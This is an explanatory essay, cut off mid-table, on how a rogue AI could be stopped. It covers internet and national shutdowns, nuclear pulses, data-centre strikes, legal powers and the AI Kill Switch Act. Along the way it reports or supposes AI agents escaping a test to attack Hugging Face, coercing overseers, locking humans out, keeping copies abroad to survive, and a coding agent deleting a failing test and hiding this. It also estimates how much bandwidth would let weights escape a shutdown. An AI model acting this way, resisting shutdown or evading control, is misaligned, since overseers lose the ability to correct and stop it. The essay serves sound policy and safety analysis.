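A drone running an AI model can still do physical harm after it loses its link, because it carries its own motors and perhaps explosives. Disconnecting a laptop that runs a model limits the model to the files and equipment it can still reach, unless a person acts on what it writes. Isolation is therefore more useful against the laptop than the drone, but only if it lasts. A few minutes online may be enough for the model to send a stolen password or receive new instructions.

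Homes rarely have the backup generators that keep a data centre running during a power cut. Without mains power, a desktop computer stops at once, and a laptop drawing 100 watts from a 100-watt-hour battery stops after an hour. A power cut could stop a copy of an AI in a house faster than one in a data centre. But if investigators know only that the copy is somewhere in a city, they would have to cut power to the whole city.

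## Could the internet or the electronics of a whole region be switched off?

A blackout in one city would do little to an AI with copies in dozens of countries. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what the US government could do about such a system. It assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials have judged it an imminent and catastrophic threat. It covers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and releasing specialised software to fight the AI. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer was responding to discussions in which "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering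 whether they would work.

### Why the internet has no master switch

The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks that carry one another's data. Each network sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this information on. Through this process, called routing, data can cross many networks without a central map.

A small group of very large carriers links most of the other networks. If they all stopped carrying traffic at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But Vermeer notes that nobody publishes a full list of these carriers and that most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. Even if the carriers stopped, a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

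The domain name system looks like an easier target. It translates names, such as a website's, into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

However, each root server is a group of machines. There are nearly 2,000 of these machines worldwide, and many other computers keep copies of their answers. If every root server stopped, most names would still work at first, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. By then an AI could have switched to numeric addresses, which need no lookup. It could easily store a list of them in advance, because a million names and their addresses take up only about 40 megabytes. Losing the name system might therefore harm people much more than the AI.

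The internet's physical connections are also too numerous to cut completely. Networks connect to one another in more than 1,000 buildings called exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. The cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. A few exchanges handle a disproportionate share of the traffic, so closing them would cause serious disruption. But large companies have private cables that bypass the exchanges, links within each country would still work, and satellites would carry some data. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time to stop a rogue AI.

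A partial shutdown could still make it much slower to copy the AI's weights between countries, though it would hardly delay short commands.

Vermeer points out that a shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the existing copies, and they would have to organise this without the internet. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants also depend on the internet, so the harm would grow with every day the shutdown lasted.

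### How fast and how complete are national shutdowns?

It can be much easier to cut off one country than the world. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), Iran has two main international gateways, and the government controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another. Iranian officials can therefore order a shutdown by instructing a few companies.

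The table compares four national shutdowns. The figures for Iran come from Aceto and colleagues, the internet-monitoring project IODA at the Georgia Institute of Technology (*From War to Sovereignty*), and Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites (Belson, *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*, 2026; *Iran Internet partially restored May 2026*, 2026).

| Shutdown | How much it cut | How long it lasted | What still got through |
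|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | About 90% of the country's networks | Five days | One provider at first, and dial-up calls to providers abroad |
| Iran, June 2025 | About 90% of international traffic | About two weeks | Millions of people using tools that evade the filters |
| Iran, January 2026 | More than 99.99% of traffic at its deepest | Ten days until the first signs of recovery, nearly 20 in all | A few approved users and some satellite terminals |
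| Iran, February to May 2026 | Well over 99% of traffic | 87 days | A growing number of approved users, and the domestic network |

Egypt's main providers disconnected within about half an hour. In Iran, Belson found that traffic fell by nearly 90% between 16:30 and 17:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 8 January 2026, but took until about 18:45 to fall to almost nothing. A 10-gigabit-per-second link that stayed open for those two and a quarter hours could have sent out ten copies of a one-terabyte model.

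Warning signs also preceded the shutdown. Local disruptions began on 29 December, and almost five hours before the main cut, Iran's largest gateway began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, a newer type of internet address that carried little of the country's traffic. An AI monitoring such signs could have moved before the shutdown started.

Even a near-total internet shutdown can leave enough capacity for a copy of an AI to escape. Suppose a country normally exchanges 5 terabits per second with the rest of the world, and a shutdown leaves 0.01% of that. The remaining 500 megabits per second could carry a terabyte in about four and a half hours. The AI would have to share this capacity with other users, though, and it would first need access to a connection the government had left open.

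The Iranian authorities could choose who stayed connected because they filtered traffic at the edge of the network instead of removing the routes. Aceto and colleagues found that about 98% of the country's ordinary internet addresses still had routes during the January shutdown. When the authorities relaxed the shutdown in late January, the services they approved included Google, ChatGPT and the software-hosting site GitHub.

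The exceptions became more common during the second shutdown. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) describes state-backed operators selling selected customers "Pro Internet" SIM cards with unfiltered access. A government trying to contain an AI would probably also exempt hospitals, banks and the army. An AI that had broken into one of these organisations could keep using that organisation's connection.

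A slow connection may also hinder people more than software. In early January, before the full shutdown, web traffic that Cloudflare classified as human fell to about 35% of its maximum, while the share of automated traffic rose. Aceto and colleagues suggest that unreliable connections frustrated people but had little effect on automated programs. A national holiday on 2 January may explain some of the drop, but the pattern is still a reason to doubt that slowing the internet would hinder an AI as much as it would hinder the people fighting it.

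Payments also need little capacity. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that a measure of Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its usual level near the start of the second shutdown to more than 75% by the end. Overall internet traffic was below 1% of its earlier level for most of that time. Some users were able to move money, but the data do not show who they were or whether ordinary households could reach their accounts.

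The second shutdown also left Iran's domestic network running, so copies of an AI inside the country could have kept exchanging data with one another even if they could not reach the outside world. In January the authorities had initially disrupted the domestic network and telephone services as well. That would have isolated the copies better, but it did more harm to the population.

### Satellite links and the cost of a shutdown

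Satellite internet lets users bypass a country's gateways. In January 2026, Iran blocked Starlink for the first time, according to Foreign Policy's *Iran's Internet Blackout by the Numbers* (2026). NTD's *Experts* (2026) reports that the authorities disrupted more than 80% of Starlink connections, and that experts suspected military-grade jamming. NTD does not explain how the figure was measured. If it is roughly right, up to a fifth of the connections kept working despite the jamming and the seizure of dishes.

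On 30 September, an Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). Digital Impact Lab points out that a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries or generators might stay online. It interprets the statement mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

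The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown directly cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. Iran's losses were probably much larger. Madory notes that, according to the communications minister, about 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy. If each lost $5 a day for 87 days, the total would exceed $4 billion. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes young people with online careers who lost their incomes.

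Restoring the connection did not immediately restore normal use. Filterwatch's *Network monitoring May 2026* (2026) reports that two days after access began to return, network capacity had reached 86% of its earlier level, but international traffic only about 60%.

Iran's government said it needed the shutdowns to prevent cyberattacks and deny information to its enemies. Madory cites the researcher Sara Bazoobandi, who argues that the shutdowns never meaningfully limited those enemies' military capabilities but did isolate citizens and conceal atrocities. A government able to disconnect a country to stop an AI could also use that ability to isolate citizens and conceal atrocities.

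### What would a nuclear pulse do?

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could damage electronics across a whole region without its blast reaching the ground. The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them give off an intense burst of radio energy called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits, as a microwave weapon does over a much smaller area. A slower part drives currents through long power lines and can damage the electricity grid.

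At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. Vermeer calculates the voltage it could create in a piece of metal 1 cm long as

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which could destroy small electronic components. Longer wires pick up more energy. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field tenfold, so the same piece of metal inside would receive only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have circuits that protect them from static electricity, and some buildings have surge protectors.

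These differences make the damage very hard to predict. In July 1962 the United States tested a nuclear weapon, Starfish Prime, about 400 km above the Pacific. The pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away, and radiation from the explosion later disabled several satellites. But we can learn little from that test about how a pulse would affect modern chips in modern buildings, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off another explosion.

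The pulse from one explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but its field exceeds 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000. A more powerful bomb does not help much, because the field strength levels off. Detonating the bomb higher up reaches a wider area but weakens the pulse. The number of explosions needed is therefore roughly the target area divided by 100,000 square kilometres.

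| Area to cover | Size in square kilometres | Explosions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The contiguous United States | About 8 million | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | About 150 |
| All the world's land | 150 million | About 1,500 |

The first two results are Vermeer's, and the third extends the same calculation. For comparison, the New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one leaves the air electrically charged, and the next can't produce a full pulse until the air recovers. Nobody knows how long that would take. An AI in an area not yet hit could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

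Data centres would be among the harder targets to damage, since many have thick walls and metal cladding. The electricity grid is more exposed, but if the pulse damaged only the grid, many data centres would keep running on their generators for days. The pulse might also damage the generators' controls, but nobody could rely on that. Meanwhile, homes and water systems over a huge area could lose power, perhaps for months if the pulse destroyed large transformers.

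The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Vermeer warns that the AI might survive in shielded robots or recover from backups after people had destroyed the computers, communications and power supplies they needed to fight it.

Other nuclear powers might also retaliate. They would detect nuclear weapons exploding above their territory and their infrastructure failing, which would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could warn them and explain its purpose, but they would have to believe the warning. Seeking their agreement would remove the plan's main advantage, that one country could act quickly by itself. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold. If officials knew where the AI was running, cutting the power to those sites would do less damage and carry less risk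 of war.

### When drones hit Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A strike near a third, in Bahrain, also damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as calling the UAE attack the first known time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

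Cybersecurity News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026) reports that firefighters then shut off both the main power and the generators at one of the burning sites. They did this to fight the fire, but it shows that an emergency service with access to the building can cut a data centre's backup power, which a utility cannot do from outside. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

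AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres that can take over from one another. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, so backup plans that assumed only one zone would go down failed. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists outages at three major banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery service with millions of users in the UAE.

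AWS told its customers to restore their systems from distant backups and move their work to Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific region. Christian explains that some could not move because the law often requires banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for the local sites to recover.

In September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline too. The attacks permanently destroyed data that existed in only one place, but customers with copies abroad could start again there.

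An AI developer with a single copy of its weights could lose the model in the same way. An AI trying to survive would have good reason to keep copies in several countries, where an attack on one site would not affect the others. The strikes also show that a single data centre serves many other people. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE began considering underground data centres after the strikes. These would be harder to damage with drones, and several metres of earth would also weaken an electromagnetic pulse.

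### How officials responded without knowing the attacker

Before choosing any of these measures, a government has to decide what it is fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to study this decision. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with 50 participants in total. They played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

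In the first part, a cyberattack hits robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second part takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

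The participants' choices in the first part depended heavily on whom they suspected:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would try to build a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI.** They would need to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

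The first and third responses conflict. If officials mobilised against China and an AI turned out to be responsible, they would have antagonised a country whose help they needed. Sharing information with China would help an enemy if China was the attacker. A real investigation could easily take longer than officials have to decide. In July 2026, OpenAI needed four days to establish that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

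The participants therefore looked for steps that would be useful no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures are much more limited than shutting down the internet, and would be easier to reverse if ordered by mistake.

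They also doubted that the government could carry out even a targeted shutdown. They did not know which machines were most at risk, which infrastructure to disconnect first or how to work with all the companies involved, some of them abroad. In the second part, their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Participants in one run added that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet systems they would use to coordinate the response.

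The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is or which response would work. RAND wrote the scenario, changed it slightly between runs and did not report how many participants favoured each option. But the conflict between the responses to China and to an AI comes from the situation itself, so a real government could face it too.

### Vermeer's conclusion and what the study leaves out

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing this situation is therefore essential. The most promising option in the paper may be specialised software, although nobody has built it for this purpose. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would shut down the AI's environment by copying itself onto the same computers and using up their processing power. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI's copies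 and delete them.

A hunter AI could have more computing power than the rogue AI, because people could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could break into. But a hunter capable enough to win might also escape human control, and tight restrictions might make it too weak. It would also need working computers and networks, so people would have to use it before they shut down the internet or damaged the electronics. Vermeer suggests roughly that order, with a nuclear pulse as the absolute last resort.

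The study is preliminary, and several of its objections assume an exceptionally capable AI. A system that could build its own routes across the internet might survive the loss of the large carriers or the domain name system. A less capable agent that sends every request to a model in a distant data centre would stop if it lost its connection. The results therefore apply best to the extreme case that Vermeer set out to examine.

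Vermeer also deliberately leaves out cutting power to individual data centres, dividing networks into isolated parts, and non-technical responses such as deterrence or persuasion. The paper excludes physical strikes and microwave weapons too, because they would be hard to use on a global scale. Vermeer's pessimism about acting alone on a worldwide scale does not rule out many smaller shutdowns at once, each carried out by people who control the equipment in their own country.

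Vermeer argues that governments could carry out fast local and national measures together if they had planned them before the crisis. If 30 countries hosted copies of the AI and 29 shut theirs down, the AI could still spread from the remaining country when the others reconnected. The plan would therefore have to specify how long countries stay disconnected and how they confirm that the last copies are gone.

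## Who may order a shutdown, and would it come in time?

If many countries are to shut down copies of an AI together, someone in each country must have the authority to order its data centres off and must use it in time. A kill switch's reliability therefore depends on these people as well as on the hardware. If a switch works 99% of the time but people use it in time in only 30% of emergencies, it stops the system in about 30% of them, and better hardware would hardly change that figure.

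A company's own staff can usually act fastest, because they control the machines and need no outside permission. But they may not see the need, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026. Colgan and colleagues add that a developer may hold back for commercial or legal reasons, and that a capable system could persuade or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Axios reports that OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, which would remove the human delay, but only on machines OpenAI controls.

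### What can US officials order today?

Colgan and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility whose activity endangers people thousands of miles away. A utility can usually disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or whose equipment is unsafe, but a data centre running a rogue AI may pay its bills and have safe wiring.

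Federal law does contain emergency powers over electricity and communications. Congress wrote them for other purposes.

| Power | Purpose | Difficulty in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department emergency orders (Federal Power Act, section 202(c)) | Keeping electricity flowing in a war or shortage | The text covers connecting, generating and delivering power, and does not mention cutting off a customer |
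| Energy Department orders in a grid security emergency (section 215A) | Protecting the grid from cyberattacks, physical attacks and electromagnetic pulses | The president must first declare an emergency, and the order must protect or restore the grid's reliability |
| Presidential power to close wire communications (Communications Act, section 706) | War or the threat of war | An AI incident may be neither, and no president has used the power on the internet |

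Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how the Trump administration's Energy Department has used the first of these powers to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration that reads the law so broadly might also try to use it to disconnect a data centre. But the owner could challenge the order in court, and the AI would keep running while the utility's lawyers decided whether to obey. The second power might fit better if the AI were attacking the grid itself.

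Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. The law is a bigger obstacle in a serious but limited emergency, such as their example of an agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations and extracts payments. Officials would have time to worry about being sued, and the agent could spread while they hesitated.

### Why the realistic route runs through the courts

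Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the most realistic way to force a shutdown if the companies involved do not act voluntarily. A court can order the data-centre operator to switch off particular machines, which works even if the building has generators.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Officials would first have to find the machines, establish who controls them and show a legal basis for the order. Somebody would then have to deliver it to a person who could carry it out.

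The seizure of the Rustock spam botnet shows that a court-ordered shutdown can work. In February 2011, Microsoft sued the botnet's unknown operators and obtained a court order to seize the servers that controlled it. In March, US marshals helped the company take servers from five hosting providers in seven American cities, all at the same time so that the operators could not move the botnet elsewhere. The investigation and the lawsuit took far longer than the seizure, and the operators were not watching the court, whereas a capable AI might be.

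Suppose officials prepare an application in four hours, a judge signs the order in two, and the data centre carries it out two hours later. That would be very fast for a court. But in those eight hours, an AI with an unrestricted one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out three full copies of a one-terabyte model. Officials could save time by drafting applications in advance, keeping a judge on call and holding an up-to-date list of people at each large data centre who can stop the machines at night.

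Contracts can give a private company the authority to act sooner. In the example by Colgan and colleagues, a different licence could have let the original developer stop the adapted agent, or required the data centre to do so on request. A lawyer told TechTarget that some companies already add provisions like a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. Such a clause gives a company permission to shut a system down, but the company also needs a working way to do it.

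### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to require Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

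An export-control order can take effect quickly because officials can send it to a single company without issuing a general rule. In August 2022, for example, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, starting immediately. Anthropic could also comply with such an order without help from a utility or a court.

Fable 5 was available again within a month. By 25 July the UK's AI Security Institute was running Mythos 5 in its tests, so the restriction no longer blocked every foreign organisation from using it.

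The episode shows that a government can quickly stop a cooperative company from offering a model, but not that it could stop a system that resisted. The order also restricted who could use the models, and would have let Americans keep using them if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Export controls would therefore be a poor tool against a dangerous agent that an American company ran in the United States for American customers.

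### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill before Congress, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a power aimed directly at AI. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

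The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach that figure. The bill exempts companies that provide the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

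Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing answers or actions;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The department would issue the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version, because a sudden shutdown could itself do harm when a hospital or a power company relies on the model.

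The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
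- a loss-of-control scenario occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of the four do not require anyone to have been hurt, so the Secretary could act before a disaster. But the system must already have done something on the list, so evidence that it might soon escape would not be enough on its own for an emergency order. The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a broader power than the bill's text does, covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

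After receiving an order, the company must act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model's weights, notify users where it can and confirm that it has done so. The government then checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own records. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

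Ordinary violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, would lose about 15% of its revenue to the higher fine, which may still be cheaper than withdrawing its main product. The fines also come only after notice and a hearing, and although they may influence a company's decision, they cannot physically stop the system. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to go to court, but that would bring back the delays of the existing route.

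### Who could still run a dangerous system?

The bill lets the Secretary give orders to companies that operate AI systems. It does not cover utilities, internet carriers or data centres unless they also meet the tests for an AI company. If an intruder or the AI had taken over the company's computers, the company might be unable to obey even if it were willing.

The example by Colgan and colleagues shows this gap. The mid-sized firm that runs the hacking agent would probably earn far less than $500 million from it, so the bill would not cover the firm. The bill might cover the original developer, but the developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's hardware. The owner of the building could switch off the copy, but the bill would not give the Secretary power to order the owner to do so. This fits the paper's wider criticism that current proposals focus on who should decide to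 stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because publishing weights for download may not count as offering a hosted service. Even if it did, the developer could not recall the copies. The bill does require the department to update its definitions every year and to consider how companies release their weights when it does so.

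The revenue test may also miss new models. If officials count each model's revenue separately, a model released in March 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would not be covered for that model until 2028. By then the company may have replaced it. The department could close this gap with a rule that counts revenue from all of a company's large models together.

### Would an escape from a test count?

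The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Without some exclusion, a company would have to report its model every time a test revealed bad behaviour, which would discourage testing.

The break-in at Hugging Face began in such a test, using a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the attack was public, so the exclusion was probably not written with this incident in mind.

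One can reasonably argue that the escape would still count. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents were on the open internet. The agents were also attacking a real company that was not part of the test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were carrying out a test task throughout. OpenAI could also argue that the bill does not cover an unreleased model because it had not offered the model to anyone.

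A court might take months to settle these points. Congress could settle them in advance by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a system leaves the test environment or affects anyone who did not agree to take part. It could also extend the law to models that companies use only internally, since these may be more capable than the ones they sell.

Even if the incident had counted, the reporting deadline would have been too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. By then OpenAI had shut down the last known copy, and the attack had been over for three weeks. The Secretary could act without a report, but would need another way to learn what had happened. DW reports that several leading companies have agreed to show US authorities new AI tools and capabilities.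 This may help officials understand a model before an emergency, but they won't learn from it that the model has escaped.

Outside testing, the definitions may be too broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to appear successful is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and it may hide what it did from a monitor. The bill, read literally, could treat this as a covered incident. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a shutdown would be hard to justify. But companies might have to send the department thousands of minor reports, and a serious one could be missed among them.

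### Where the bill stands, and what California is planning

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. According to Broadband Breakfast, House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, which puts Lieu in the leadership that will set the House's agenda from January. That would help Lieu reintroduce the bill if it lapses. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and legislation from Representative Thomas Kean among recent proposals to require AI kill switches.

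California, by contrast, has started by asking whether a switch would work. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. One option was to require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation repeatedly checking that it works. The order gives nobody the power to shut down an AI. Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a similar idea two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

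The recommendations published on 18 November include letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Lawmakers would have to turn this into law. The independent checks will also take time, because the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving the organisations that would do them.

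H.R. 9917, a federal bill, requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but provides for an inspection only after an emergency order. Regular outside checks would fill that gap. An inspector who watched a company stop a running model once or twice a year could find broken procedures, forgotten copies of the model and staff without the necessary access before a real shutdown was needed.

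A state order could reach well beyond California. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based in the state, and a company can stop its own servers wherever they are. But federal law might limit what California can require. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal ones, though nobody had published its text by late November.

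### Should governments have this power?

Supporters want to settle who is in charge before a crisis. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie, speaking for an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls it a commonsense safeguard. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion article on Lieu's website, argues that the recent incidents leave no time to wait. Clear authority to order a shutdown could also help a company that wants to stop its model but fears losing customers to a competitor or being sued for breaking contracts. The company could more easily defend a shutdown that the government had ordered.

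A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* warns that if too few people hold the authority to order a shutdown, they can abuse it for political or commercial ends, but if too many share it, it is useless in an emergency. The risk of abuse is realistic. In the coal-plant orders that Klass and Owen describe, an administration used a power designed for wars and sudden emergencies to pursue its energy policy. A future administration could claim loss of control to punish an AI company that had criticised it.

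H.R. 9917 places some limits on the Secretary's power to order a shutdown. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, report to Congress, and respond in proportion to the incident. But neither official can block an order, the first appeal goes back to the Secretary, and orders have no expiry date. A better arrangement would let the Secretary act at once but end the order after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. This would keep the speed of an executive decision while making a long shutdown depend on independent review.

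False alarms are a separate danger, because real emergencies should be much rarer than suspicious behaviour. Suppose officials watch 20 systems and each produces one convincing false alarm every 1,000 days. That makes

20 × 365 / 1,000 = 7.3 false alarms a year.

If a real emergency happens once every five years, fewer than 3% of the alarms are real. If each shutdown costs users $50 million, shutting down after every alarm costs about $1.9 billion over five years, which is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that in the one real emergency. If officials slow or isolate the system first, at a tenth of the cost, the total falls to about $190 million. The milder steps in H.R. 9917 are therefore valuable even to people who care mainly about stopping a dangerous AI, because officials who can take a cheap first step have less reason to wait for certainty.

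The switch could also become a target. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article opposing the bill, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to the company would then fail unless the company had a cut-off that did not depend on those passwords. The bill leaves this detail to the department's rules, which could require a hand-operated cut-off inside the building.

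Government power also largely stops at the border. A US order can reach servers abroad if an American company controls them, but not a foreign criminal group running a downloaded model on rented machines. US officials would have to ask the other country for help, which is slow even between friendly governments. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about 10 months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence.

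Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, each keep a contact point that other members can reach at any hour, including for urgent requests to preserve evidence. Governments could set up similar contacts for AI shutdowns, but these would help only if the person who answered had the legal power to stop a data centre and knew whom to call there.

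## Do several weak shutdown measures add up to a strong one?

Any single shutdown measure can fail, so anyone preparing for a loss of control would want several. Together they can be much more reliable than any one alone, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

### Chains and alternatives

A single cut works like a chain. It stops the system only if all five conditions hold, from finding the hardware to making sure that no copy takes over. Suppose each condition holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. (The probabilities here and in the examples that follow are invented, and do not estimate how often real measures work.) The chance that all five hold is

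0.9⁵ = 0.59,

or 59%. To reach 90%, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time. One weak condition can undo the rest: if four hold 99% of the time and the fifth only half the time, the cut works 48% of the time.

Shutdown measures are alternatives if any one of them would stop the system on its own. Suppose a company can shut down the model through software, disconnect the building from its networks, or have a cloud provider suspend the account. If each measure works half the time and their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases, so at least one works in 87.5%.

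Now suppose that in 30% of emergencies a single event defeats all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If each measure still works half the time overall, it must work in 0.5/0.7 = 71% of the other emergencies. The chance that at least one works is then

0.7 × (1 − 0.286³) = 0.68,

or 68%. Adding more measures with the same weakness can never raise it above 70%.

| Measures | Chance that at least one works |
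|---|---|
| Three independent measures, each working half the time | 87.5% |
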